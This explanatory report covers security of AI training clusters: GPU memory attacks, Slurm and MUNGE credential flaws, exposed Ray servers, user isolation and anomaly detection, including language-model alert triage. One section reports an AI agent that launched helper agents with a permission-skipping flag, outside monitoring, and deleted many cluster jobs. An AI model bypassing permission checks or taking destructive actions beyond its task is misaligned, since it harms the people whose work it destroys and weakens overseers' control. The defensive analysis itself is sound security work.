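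Neither attack worked on the kind of memory found in NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs. GPUHammer caused no flips on an A100, and GPUThor caused none on the cards it tested with the same type of high-bandwidth memory. All four vulnerable cards are also from an older generation than the H100, so the results don't show whether an attacker could damage weights on a GPU in confidential mode. But Lin and colleagues warn that newer server GPUs still use ECC of similar strength, which triple flips could get past if somebody found a way to cause them.

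The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA published new advice in late August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer treats it as enough by itself. NVIDIA also advises administrators to switch on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a GPU can reach, and to use data-centre GPUs where security matters most.

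NVIDIA also advises watching for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets, since a sudden increase could signal an attack. But the most dangerous errors, which ECC wrongly "corrects", don't trigger the card's usual fault response. Lin and colleagues also found that the counter for repaired errors largely stops after a few thousand. OSG tells administrators to start with shared systems where users can run any GPU program.

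## Why do attackers want control of the job scheduler?

A job scheduler starts each user's programs with that user's permissions. An intruder who controls it can therefore read a laboratory's data, alter its training runs or stop them all, without breaking into the machines one by one.

Supercomputers attracted intruders long before anyone trained language models on them. *Chat AI* (Doosthosseini, Decker and colleagues, 2024) lists their motives as stealing research data, interrupting the work and using the hardware to mine cryptocurrency. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) reports that break-ins in May 2020 forced computing centres in Germany, Switzerland, Britain and possibly Spain offline for hours and perhaps days, seriously affecting COVID-19 research. The paper adds that after a break-in, an operator may no longer be able to trust the data and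 results on the system. For an AI company, that could mean throwing away checkpoints that took weeks to produce.

### One job, from submission to record

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on 16 machines for three days, on a cluster that uses Slurm. The researcher logs in to a *login node*, a shared machine for preparing work, and runs the `sbatch` command on a script. The script contains the number of machines, a time limit and the instructions for starting the training. `sbatch` sends the request to Slurm's central controller, `slurmctld`, along with proof of the researcher's numeric user ID.

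An intruder in the researcher's account can read the script, which usually shows where the dataset and checkpoints are, and can edit it so that training starts from a different file. The damage is limited to what the researcher has permission to access, unless the intruder has *root* rights, the unlimited rights of a Linux administrator, on a machine that can submit jobs. The *Quick Start Administrator Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, warns that people with root on their own workstations could read the cluster's security keys and run jobs as root on the cluster.

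When a researcher submits a job, the controller, `slurmctld`, checks that they may use the machines, puts the job in a queue and chooses machines for it. Whoever controls `slurmctld` can see every user's jobs and can delay, change or cancel any of them. The controller keeps its records of current jobs in a directory on disk. If it restarts without access to that directory, it cancels every queued and running job, so an attacker could stop all work on the cluster by deleting a few files. A backup controller would not help, because it reads the same files.

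When 16 machines are free, Slurm starts the script on the first of them. The script calls another command, `srun`, which requests permission from the controller to start the training program and receives a signed list of the machines it may use. `srun` passes this list to `slurmd`, the Slurm program that runs on every computing machine. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* explains that the controller does not take part in this step, to save its capacity. The list is signed because it passes through the researcher's own command, and a dishonest user might otherwise add machines to it. The first `slurmd` checks the signature and forwards the request to the other 15.

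`slurmd` runs as root because it has to start and stop programs for any user. An intruder who takes it over can read everything on the machine it runs on, including the model weights in memory if the machine doesn't use confidential computing.

On each machine, `slurmd` then starts `slurmstepd`, which manages the job there. In SchedMD's simplified description, `slurmstepd` starts as root, sets up the network and a container for the job, and switches to the researcher's user ID before it starts the training program. Until that switch, `slurmstepd` handles the researcher's input with root rights, so a bug in how it handles that input could give any user root rights.

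The job ends when the program finishes, when its time runs out or when somebody cancels it. In the last two cases, `slurmd` asks the program to stop, waits for a set period and then kills it. A well-written training program uses the wait to save a checkpoint. An intruder who can kill the program without warning destroys all the work since the last checkpoint.

If the cluster keeps a central record of jobs, a program called `slurmdbd` writes it to an accounting database. A rival could use these records to learn, for example, who is running the big experiments and how many machines they use. An intruder who can change the database could raise their own limits or remove evidence that investigators would need. Stopping `slurmdbd` achieves less, because the controller then stores new records itself, as Vogt notes in a course for system administrators.

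### One key for the whole cluster

All these programs must identify who sent each message. By default, Slurm uses a separate program called MUNGE, which creates and checks *credentials*. When the researcher runs `sbatch`, the command requests a credential from `munged`, the MUNGE service on the same machine. `munged` gets the caller's user ID from the operating system, so the caller can't fake it. It encrypts the credential with a secret key and adds a *message authentication code*, a kind of checksum that only somebody with the key can compute.

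The controller passes the credential to the `munged` service on its own machine, which uses the same key to decrypt it, check the code and recover the user ID. According to MUNGE's manual, each credential is valid for a limited time. `munged` tracks unexpired credentials so that nobody can use one twice.

MUNGE protects credentials with a message authentication code, which, unlike a digital signature, uses the same key for signing and checking, so every machine that can check a credential could also forge one. The controller, the accounting server, the login nodes and all the computing machines have a copy of the key. On a cluster of 1,000 machines, an intruder needs to get the key from only one of them to create a credential for any user, including root.

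In February 2026, *CVE-2026-25506* (Dunlap, 2026) described a flaw in MUNGE that Titouan Lazard of the security company LEXFO had found. An ordinary user with access to a machine could send `munged` a malformed message that overwrote part of its memory, extract the subkey for the message authentication codes, and use the leaked key material to forge credentials for any user. The flaw affected every version from 0.5 to 0.5.17, and Dunlap, who maintains MUNGE, fixed it in 0.5.18. There was no sign that anyone had exploited it.

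The flaw was in MUNGE, not Slurm, but most Slurm clusters accept any identity that comes in a valid MUNGE credential. Wickberg (2026), who directs Slurm's system software at NVIDIA, therefore told administrators in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* to treat the flaw as a local-root exploit, which lets an ordinary user of a machine become its administrator. If anything, the term understates the problem, because a forged credential works on every machine that shares the key.

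Installing the fix was easy, and several administrators who replied to Wickberg had updated running clusters without harming any jobs. But the update doesn't stop someone from using a key they have already copied. To make a stolen key useless, administrators have to replace it on every machine. Until they finish, machines with the new key can't check credentials from machines with the old one, so parts of the cluster would be unable to communicate while jobs were running.

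Wickberg wrote that there was no safe way to replace the key on a running cluster, and advised sites that had updated promptly to keep their existing key. Dunlap advised sites to schedule a maintenance window and replace it. Dunlap's advice seems better for a cluster with many outside users, because the faulty versions had been in use for years and a quick update in February does not protect against someone who took the key in January. A small laboratory that trusts everyone with an account has a stronger case for waiting.

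Slurm has had its own replacement for MUNGE since version 23.11, and the February flaw didn't affect it. The replacement still depends on one secret that every machine holds, so a stolen copy is as dangerous as a stolen MUNGE key, but recovering from a theft is much easier. According to SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*, versions since 24.05 can use a file of several named keys, each with an optional expiry date. Administrators can introduce a new key and retire the old one without restarting the whole cluster at once. A cluster that still uses MUNGE can't switch to the replacement while jobs are running, so Wickberg did not recommend it as an emergency fix.

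### The flaws of September 2026

Seven months later, SchedMD fixed a larger group of flaws in Slurm itself. Wickberg's announcement of the fixed versions lists the flaws under eight identifiers, and they affect almost every stage of the researcher's job.

| Stage of the job | Identifier | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing machines for a program | CVE-2026-65165 | A user's list of machines could disagree with the number requested |
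| Copying files to the machines | CVE-2026-65107 | A user could write files where they had no permission, or crash `slurmd` |
| Forwarding messages between machines | CVE-2026-65138 | A malformed message could crash `slurmd` or make it read the wrong memory |
| Preparing the program | CVE-2026-65108 | An oversized setting could overflow `slurmstepd`'s memory |
| Running the program | CVE-2026-65168 | An invalid request could crash `slurmstepd` |
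| Cleaning up a container | CVE-2026-65109 | `slurmstepd` could delete files outside the container's own directory |
| Recording the job | CVE-2026-65139 | Unsafe text could get into a database query |
| Managing accounts | CVE-2026-65140 | An operator could alter the accounts of full administrators |

Two of these flaws look especially serious for an AI laboratory. One is the file-copying flaw in `sbcast`, which sends a file to all of a job's machines. Linux gives people access to shared files through groups, and Debian's *CVE-2026-65107* explains that a user could alter the list of groups sent with the file. That user could then write to places that only other groups should be able to change, perhaps including another project's dataset.

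The overflow in `slurmstepd` happens while root is still handling a user's input. Debian's *CVE-2026-65108* confirms that the program has root permissions at that point and that an attacker controls the overflow. Bugs of this kind sometimes only crash a program, but in the worst case they let the attacker run code with the program's permissions.

SchedMD told its paying customers about the flaws on 19 August and gave them patches on request. Everyone else had to wait for the public release, planned for 2 September. On 24 August, UC Davis' *Emergency Slurm update September 2nd* (2026) announced maintenance on three clusters from 8 am to 6 pm on the release day. Slurm would not start any job that might still be running when maintenance began, so a nine-day job submitted on the afternoon of the announcement would have had to wait until the maintenance was over. The university also warned that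 it might cancel jobs already running.

An AI company's machines sit idle during a maintenance window. If a cluster has 10,000 GPUs and each costs, say, $2 an hour, ten hours of maintenance costs $200,000, not counting the delay to the research. A company in the middle of a long training run might therefore put off an update.

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) rated the flaws as high severity and told customers with existing clusters to destroy and recreate their machines or the whole cluster, because redeploying the software would not update machines already running. In late November, Debian still listed the Slurm package in its older release, Debian 12, as vulnerable, although attackers had been able to study the published fixes for nearly three months.

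### Ray and Kubernetes

Slurm was designed for shared supercomputers, so it has always had to distinguish between users. *Ray* is an open-source system that spreads Python programs across many machines. Its developers instead expected each team to run it on a private network, and by default anyone who could reach Ray's job interface could submit a job without stealing a key or exploiting a bug.

Many teams left that interface open to the internet. In March 2024, Oligo Security found attackers exploiting this in a campaign it named ShadowRay, and it found a second campaign in November 2025. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* reports that the second group, which called itself IronErn440, distributed its malware through the code-sharing site GitLab and used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency.

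At the time of the first campaign, Oligo Security had found only a few thousand exposed Ray servers. Its *ShadowRay 2.0* puts the later number at more than 200,000, while eSecurity Planet quotes the researchers as saying more than 230,000. Both figures include honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and servers that Oligo had not confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, so neither is a count of victims. Many of the servers did belong to active startups and research laboratories. Mining cryptocurrency is a fairly mild use of this access, since an intruder who can run programs on a training cluster could also copy the model.

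Keeping Ray off the internet isn't always enough. Paganini (2026) reported in August, in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, that attackers were using a second flaw, CVE-2025-62593, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Versions before 2.52.0 tried to block requests from web browsers by checking whether the browser's identifying text began with "Mozilla", but a browser can change that text. A malicious web page could therefore use an engineer's browser to reach a Ray cluster from inside the private network. Teams need to install version 2.52.0 or later as well as keep Ray off the internet.

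*Kubernetes*, the usual scheduler for cloud services, keeps programs running in containers. Slurm starts a job only when all the machines it needs are free, which suits training. A service can start with a few machines and add more as they become available. Kubernetes has user accounts and detailed permissions, so its typical weakness is a program with more permissions than it needs.

Some companies now run Slurm on top of Kubernetes. This setup uses Slurm's own authentication instead of MUNGE, but SchedMD notes that every host in the cluster still needs the shared key. These companies have two schedulers to protect, and an intruder with full control of Kubernetes could probably get Slurm's key too.

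### Keeping users apart

Prout and colleagues run the supercomputers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they have tried to make every user feel like the only person on the machine. They thought it was hopeless to make users' software safer instead, because almost everyone on a supercomputer writes code, few are professional programmers, and new students arrive every autumn. The system itself therefore has to contain the damage that unsafe code causes.

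Linux normally lets everyone on a machine list everyone else's programs, including the commands that started them, which can contain file paths or even passwords. Prout and colleagues began by switching this off and making the equivalent change in Slurm, so that users can't see each other's jobs. When somebody found a flaw in Slurm in 2020, the Linux change already blocked it at the laboratory.

They also changed how Slurm assigns machines. Once a user has a job on a machine, only that user's jobs can run there, and only people with a running job on it can log in. This would have kept GPUHammer's attacker off the victim's graphics card. It would not have stopped GPUThor's attacker from taking over the host, but only one user's work would have been on it at the time.

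Linux users can usually make a file readable by everyone on the system with one command. Prout and colleagues changed the laboratory's Linux kernel to prevent ordinary users from doing this. Users can share files only within an approved project group, and the project's leader decides who joins.

The network rule is the most unusual part because the laboratory's firewall allows or blocks connections according to the users involved. An ordinary firewall goes by machines and programs, but researchers write new programs all the time, so nobody could keep the list up to date. When a program on machine A tries to connect to one on machine B, machine B checks who owns each program. It allows the connection if the owner is the same, or if the person connecting belongs to a group that the receiving program accepts. The firewall checks only new connections, so it doesn't slow down the data that follows.

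This doesn't separate two jobs run by the same person. If a researcher's test job loads a malicious package, the job can still connect to that researcher's main training run. A stricter firewall would allow connections only among the machines in one job. Slurm already has a list of each job's machines and can change network settings before each program starts, so the rule seems feasible. It would get in the way of researchers who deliberately connect their jobs, for example to watch a training run from a notebook.

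GPUs need a separate precaution because they don't clear their memory between jobs. Without one, the next user could find part of the previous user's model in memory. At the laboratory, Slurm runs a cleaning step after every job.

Prout and colleagues acknowledge a few remaining gaps. Users can still see the names of files in shared temporary directories. Programs can also avoid the firewall by setting up connections directly over InfiniBand, the fast network that many clusters use. Most programs first set up their InfiniBand traffic through an ordinary connection, which the firewall checks, but a malicious program wouldn't have to.

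The design also depends on the user ID for nearly all of its rules, a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. If a cluster uses MUNGE, anyone who steals the key can submit a job under somebody else's ID, and the file permissions and firewall would then treat the thief as that person. The paper doesn't report any attempt to break the system, so the evidence that it works is mostly the laboratory's experience of running it. The design is probably very good at preventing accidents and at limiting what one stolen account can do, but it would do little against an attacker with the cluster's key.

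A research centre in Göttingen wanted to offer a public chat service that ran on its Slurm cluster. The web server had to be reachable from the internet and also needed a key to log in to the cluster. Doosthosseini and colleagues restricted that key so that the cluster runs one fixed program, whatever command the key's user sends. Somebody who breaks into the web server can send requests to that program but can't get a general login. The cluster's safety then depends mainly on how well the program handles hostile requests.

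Much of this experience has gone into official guidance. Prout and Reuther are among the 17 people who wrote NIST's security overlay for high-performance computing, SP 800-234, which became final on 4 May 2026 after a 2025 draft. It builds on an earlier guide, SP 800-223, in which Guo and colleagues described the four zones of a cluster and the threats to each. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapted 60 security controls from the moderate version of NIST's general list for supercomputers, where a measure that is harmless in an office can greatly reduce performance. For example, Prout and colleagues report that the fixes for two processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, slowed systems by 15 to 40 percent.

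NIST chooses among low, moderate and high lists of security controls according to how much harm a breach would do. NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026) presents its controls as a foundation that organisations can add to, and a company with valuable weights should do so. NIST's moderate list is a reasonable start for a university, but it isn't designed to keep out the most capable states.

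### The agent that deleted the jobs

All these measures assume that the person behind an account knows what the account is doing. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent ended up deleting a large number of jobs. The company disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report, which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes in detail.

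The agent started other agents to help with the task. Because of outdated instructions, it ran them with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, a setting that lets an agent act without asking for approval. The company wasn't logging this employee's use of AI, and its automated monitoring didn't cover the new agents. One of these agents deleted the jobs, and staff discovered the agents only because the jobs had disappeared.

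Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is plausible, but the company can't confirm it without a record of what the agent was doing. A scheduler's database might show which account cancelled a job, but not what the agent was trying to do, or even whether the agent or the employee gave the command.

A separate account for each agent would help with both problems. On a Slurm cluster, ordinary users can cancel only their own jobs. An agent that works through an employee's account can cancel all of that employee's jobs, or every job on the cluster if the employee is an administrator. With its own ordinary account, the agent could have canceled only the jobs it had started, and the records would have shown which commands were the agent's.

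Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping permissions. When it published the report, its monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters (Zvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, describes wider monitoring that covers most internal use of its leading models as agents. The company was also still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

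## How do adaptive tools detect an attack on a training cluster?

A thief who copies checkpoints, or a user who mines cryptocurrency on spare GPUs at night, leaves less obvious signs than the missing jobs that exposed Anthropic's runaway agents. The operator has to find those signs in logs and measurements that mostly record ordinary work.

### What a cluster gives off

| Signal | What an attack might look like | A harmless cause |
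|---|---|---|
| Logins | A stolen account opens machines its owner never uses | The owner has joined another project |
| Job requests | An account suddenly asks for ten times its usual number of GPUs | A deadline is near |
| Network flows | A long, steady transfer goes to a new address | The laboratory has changed its backup service |
| File access | One account reads every checkpoint | An engineer is moving a project to new storage |
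| Power draw | A machine with no job uses as much power as a busy one | A part is faulty |
| GPU activity | Heavy memory traffic with little arithmetic, as in Rowhammer | A researcher is testing an unusual model |

Each sign can have a harmless cause, so an operator learns more by comparing several. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) measured wasted energy on a large academic AI cluster by matching second-by-second readings of GPU power, activity, clock speeds and communication to job records from Slurm, the cluster's scheduler. The same matching is useful for security because a GPU running at full power is suspicious only if the scheduler has assigned it no job.

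Detection also depends on how often an instrument takes a reading. *Bit2Watt* (2026), which describes an attack that works through the power demand of GPU programs, compares the usual instruments. NVIDIA's monitoring interface, NVML, can report a GPU's power 450 times a second, but the unit that supplies a whole rack reports once a second. The attack's pattern became smoother and harder to see the further from the GPU the researchers measured it, and coarse readings gave only limited detection.

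### Fixed rules and learned baselines

The simplest detector is a fixed rule, such as an alarm that goes off whenever a machine is overloaded. The National Research Platform, a scientific cluster that runs on Kubernetes, started with this rule because intruders were mining cryptocurrency through unsecured services that its users had set up. But according to *The National Research Platform* (2025), the overloads often turned out to be legitimate work. The operators switched to Falco, an open-source tool that records the commands a program runs, their arguments and the container they run in. Falco's rules are also fixed, but they check what a program does instead of how hard the machine is working, and the operators report that they can now identify miners much faster.

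People can read a fixed rule, and it works from the first day, but it fails when an attacker does something nobody wrote a rule for, or when the suspicious act is normal for some people and not for others. A learned baseline handles the second case better. *Detecting malicious logins as graph anomalies* (Powell, 2019) used real login records from a company network to model which machines each highly privileged user normally moved between. The method detected most kinds of simulated intruder and raised significantly fewer false alarms than a rule that flags every first login to a machine, since people have good reasons to use new machines. *NVision-PA* had earlier applied a similar idea to supercomputers, trying to recognise stolen accounts by the commands their users ran.

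Pochelu, Cartiaux and Schleich (2026) point out in *What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems?* that rules are often easier to run than a learned baseline, because the baseline needs well-prepared data and someone to check that it still fits as the data changes.

### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Designers restrict its middle layer so that the network can't just copy the numbers through, for example by making the layer narrow or by penalising the network for using many of the layer's units at once. The network then has to learn how the numbers normally go together, for instance that a busy processor runs fast, uses more power and gets hotter.

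The operator trains the network only on readings from normal periods, then feeds it new ones. The average difference between the readings and the network's version of them is the *reconstruction error*, which serves as the alarm score:

e = (|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |x_F − y_F|) / F

Here *x* is a reading, *y* is the network's version of it and *F* is the number of readings. The invented example below uses four readings from one machine, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

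| Reading | Normal: actual | Normal: rebuilt | Difference | Altered: actual | Altered: rebuilt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor load | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Clock speed | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Power | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Temperature | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Average (*e*) | | | 0.02 | | | 0.21 |

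Each altered reading would be normal on an idle machine, which also has a slow clock and uses little power, but a slow clock under a heavy load is strange. The network's training data did not include that combination, so the network reproduces it badly.

The operator then needs an error threshold for raising an alarm. In *Anomaly Detection using Autoencoders in High Performance Computing Systems*, Borghesi, Lombardi and colleagues (2018) set it at a percentile of the errors in normal data. For one machine, 95 percent of those errors were below 0.082. With a threshold of 0.082, the altered readings in the table would raise an alarm and the normal ones would not.

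The researchers tested the method on D.A.V.I.D.E., a supercomputer with 45 computing nodes at the Italian consortium CINECA. They collected 166 readings per node, averaged over five-minute intervals, for 83 days in spring 2018, and trained a separate autoencoder for each node they studied. On 13 of those days, they deliberately misconfigured some nodes by fixing the processors at their lowest or highest speed. The autoencoders' average error was 1.08 times the training error in normal periods and 14.54 times in misconfigured ones, and the method classified 88 to 96 percent of the readings correctly.

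The detector had more trouble with processors fixed at their highest speed, because a busy supercomputer runs close to that speed anyway. On one node where this was the main fault, raising the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile cut the F-score for anomalies from 0.90 to 0.52. The F-score combines *precision*, the share of alarms that are right, with *recall*, the share of anomalies that the detector catches. An intruder whose job resembles ordinary training would be hard to catch for the same reason. The test was somewhat easy, because the researchers split the normal readings at random between training and testing the detector. Many test readings therefore came from within minutes of a training reading, so the test is weak evidence of how well the detector would work months later.

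*Online Anomaly Detection in HPC Systems* (Borghesi, Libri and colleagues, 2019) reports the same average errors, so it is not an independent confirmation, but it shows that the method can run live. A small computer attached to each node checked a set of readings in 11 milliseconds without taking processor time from the node. One autoencoder shared by all nodes worked less well than separate ones. Its error rose to only 6.29 in misconfigured periods, compared with 14.54 for the separate ones.

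They expected to retrain the networks every few months, which took about 20 seconds per node. Retraining is necessary because normal activity changes. In *INSIGHT-HPC*, Kadel, Li and Chen (2026) describe a node at Texas Tech University whose usual air temperature shifted noticeably after maintenance, although nothing was wrong. Their system calculates separate averages for the periods before and after such a change. For power and temperature, it also judges each deviation against the spread of the previous 14 days, so it adapts without full retraining. The system keeps that spread between half and five times its original value. A cap like this would also limit an intruder who tried to shift the baseline a little at a time, as the backup thief did.

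### Ten attacks in ten million events

A threshold at the 95th percentile flags 5 percent of normal readings by definition. With a reading every five minutes, 45 busy nodes produce 12,960 readings a day, so about 650 would be false alarms. An operator could tolerate that if most alarms were real. Many alarms on D.A.V.I.D.E. were real because the researchers had misconfigured nodes on about one day in six, but attacks are much rarer, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

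Suppose a cluster records ten million events a day and ten of them are hostile. A detector catches 99 percent of hostile events and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. It will catch about ten hostile events and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

(r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where *p* is the share of events that are hostile, *r* is the share of those that the detector catches and *f* is the false-positive rate. Here the result is about 0.001, or one real alarm in a thousand. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, a day's alarms take 834 hours, the work of more than 100 people. Catching every hostile event would hardly change this, since only a lower false-positive rate makes the pile smaller.

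Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false alarms. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, only about ten of the 10,000 false alarms would remain, and about half of all alarms would be real. But the mistakes are rarely independent. A researcher who starts an unusual experiment changes the power draw, network traffic and file access at once. If the second detector flagged one in ten of the first one's false alarms, 1,000 would remain.

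Kadel and colleagues measured how much it helps to combine different checks. Their system runs three. The first looks for statistically unusual readings, partly with an autoencoder. The second compares a node with others running the same job and with earlier jobs of the same kind. The third tests whether power and temperature fit the workload. They tried several ways of combining the results on 12 days of data from 118 nodes.

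| When the system raises an alert | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three parts flags something | 31.8% | 98.8% |
| At least two agree | 53.7% | 91.1% |
| All three agree | 57.1% | 17.1% |
| A trained model weighs the evidence | 91.3% | 81.7% |

A rule that required all three kinds of evidence to agree missed most faults, because some faults show up in only one or two. The trained model did much better because it had learned from labelled faults which combinations indicated a fault. In one case from the training period, a job raised a GPU node's power draw from 690 watts to about 915. The statistical part of the system reacted, but the job was routine and the temperature was consistent with the power draw, so the system sent no alert.

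The system also ranks its alerts, so that staff with limited time can start with the most reliable. Alerts in the top tier were right 97.9 percent of the time, but that tier caught only about half the faults. Including the lowest tier raised the share of faults caught to 89.9 percent but lowered the share of correct alerts to 81.3 percent.

These figures come from a period with far more faults than usual, because the researchers injected 140 of the 169 themselves. Their published rates imply about 14 false alerts in the 12 days. If there had been only one real event in that time, the same detector would have produced 14 false alerts out of 15. A small team could still handle that, since it is little more than one false alert a day. A bigger problem for security is that the system classifies each episode from a summary of the whole episode. By the time the episode ends, a thief with a fast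 connection might have copied all the weights.

### Attackers, misuse or only faults?

Kadel and colleagues looked for faults, such as failed fans and sensors that stopped reporting, and so did Borghesi and colleagues. One injected fault added 130 watts to a node with no job, which is roughly what hidden cryptocurrency mining might look like, but neither study included anyone trying to break in or avoid detection.

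Administrators often can't tell what a user is running, because a program can have any name. Copos and Peisert tried to detect misuse by identifying programs from electric power alone, in an earlier experiment done between 2015 and 2017 and described in *Catch Me If You Can* (2020). One sensor measured the current to a rack of 36 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory 120 times a second. The researchers recorded 50 runs each of 12 standard test programs and trained a classifier on short stretches of the recordings.

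When the rack ran one program at a time, the classifier identified three of the programs perfectly but recognised another only 3 percent of the time. Two more finished too quickly to classify. The researchers then simulated a busy rack by adding recordings together. Even with ten other programs running, the classifier identified one program that used a lot of power with about 93 percent precision and recall, but its results for others fell sharply. Mining also uses a lot of power, so the method suits it fairly well. However, the classifier can identify only programs it has trained on, and the researchers didn't test it on a miner or a deliberately disguised program. Most racks also lack such a fast sensor.

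*SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) examined program files using *fuzzy hashes*. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a fuzzy hash changes only a little when the file changes slightly. Two versions of the same program therefore get similar hashes, and software can score the similarity from 0 to 100. On LUMI, a large European supercomputer, 12 volunteers let SIREN record 13,448 jobs and about 2.3 million processes over three months. One program's name and location revealed nothing about it, but its hashes exactly matched those of a known climate program.

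An operator might detect a renamed miner the same way, if they had a hash of similar mining software. But SIREN caught no attackers or misuse in this trial, and its participants were volunteers, the people least likely to be hiding something. SIREN also can't yet inspect containers or programs that include all their libraries, so someone could use either to evade it.

Pochelu and colleagues screened about 1,800 publications from 2019 to 2025 and found 74 on using AI to run supercomputers. They call cybersecurity a niche within this field, with little evidence from systems in real use. One detector in their tables of fault-detection studies, RUAD, adds a memory of earlier readings to the autoencoder. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) reports that the CINECA team's work in this direction outperformed its older approach.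 On ten months of operating data, RUAD scored 0.77 and ordinary autoencoders at most 0.75, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. These scores are much less impressive than the results on deliberate misconfigurations, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

Two detectors from 2025 did better in their developers' own tests. NodeSentry reached an F-score above 0.876, and Refine reached 0.88 even though its training data contained anomalies. This matters for security because an operator can't be certain that nobody broke in while the detector was learning what is normal. But good results don't always carry over to another cluster. When Kadel and colleagues ran NodeSentry on their own data, it scored only 0.552, against 0.862 for their system, which had the advantage of learning from labelled faults. On another group's data, where only the statistical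 part of their system could run, their system scored slightly lower than an older detector called Prodigy.

One security study in the review also shows how misleading accuracy can be when the thing to detect is rare. Its classifiers, trained to find faulty firewall rules, had a reported accuracy of 97 to 98 percent. The data had 289,320 errors among 4.6 billion samples. If the test set had the same proportions, a program that never flagged anything would have been more than 99.99 percent accurate.

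The miners on the National Research Platform are the clearest case of real misuse in this work, and the platform's operators chose fixed rules to find them. Researchers have mostly tested learned detectors on broken machines, whose faults aren't deliberately hidden, so the operators' choice doesn't prove that these detectors fail against attackers.

### Can a language model investigate the alarms?

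Somebody still has to *triage* the alerts, which means deciding whether to close each one or pass it to a specialist. A language model can help in ways that a numerical detector can't. Suppose an account logs in from a new computer at 03:10 and submits a small job at 03:14, the job then reads 40 checkpoint files, and three detectors each send an alert. A language model can group the alerts into one case, explain in plain words why they belong together, and search the logs to see whether the account's owner has done this before.

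*CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of such agents, describes security staff who receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites industry reports that 40 to 45 percent of alerts are false, far fewer than 999 in 1,000, probably in part because the two figures define "false" differently. Many alerts correctly report a suspicious pattern, such as an administrator copying a large database, that turns out to be legitimate work. An analyst still spends time on these alerts and finds no attack.

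*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test so far. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a company network, including an attack, through a working alarm system. They selected 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. A language-model agent received one alert at a time and had to search the logs for evidence before deciding whether to dismiss the alert.

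All five standard ways of organising the agent missed between 40.4 and 70.2 percent of the attack alerts, partly because the agents treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. When their searches for surrounding activity found nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88 percent of the attack alerts, although they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own work made things worse. With one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

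Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among four agents. The first plans the investigation and proposes a decision, and the second runs the searches. The third looks for faults in the proposal without seeing the reasoning behind it. The fourth acts as a judge, requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on, and can order another round of searches. This design missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts, but it passed 18.4 percent of all alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14 percent for the standard approaches. It worked nearly as well with a small open model, which a laboratory could run on its own machines without sending its logs to another company.

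The improvement is large, but the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. All but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, which has little in common with stealing weights through a valid account. Attacks also made up nearly one in five alerts, which is a generous base rate. From the published figures, the system seems to have passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate, it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier calculation to about 120 and keep nearly all of the ten real ones. Analysts would then find a real attack in about one of every 13 cases they opened, which is a manageable day's work. This assumes that the system would do as well on a cluster's alerts, which nobody has yet shown.

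*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports better results with less structure. In its triage test, GPT-5 recognised false alarms almost perfectly and identified most real attacks. However, Tsegai and colleagues point out that the test supplied a selected recording of network traffic with each alert, so the model had to interpret the evidence but did not have to search for it.

There is much less evidence on time saved. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype in which a language model reduced the average triage time from 7.5 to 6 minutes and caught every attack, whereas fixed rules caught three-quarters of them. But the times were simulated, and the test had only six invented alerts, so the model caught just one more attack than the rules did. A better study would time real analysts on the same alerts with and without a language model. Until somebody publishes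 one for this kind of work, vendors' promises of hours saved deserve little weight, particularly if they leave out the attacks that the faster process missed.

### Watching the GPU as well

Most security software watches the main processor, or CPU. It records which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact. On an AI cluster, the CPU may do little more than send instructions to the GPUs. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) describes earlier research in which CPU measurements were not enough to detect cryptocurrency mining on a GPU. After the researchers added GPU readings such as power, temperature and memory use, they detected 99.86 percent of the miners.

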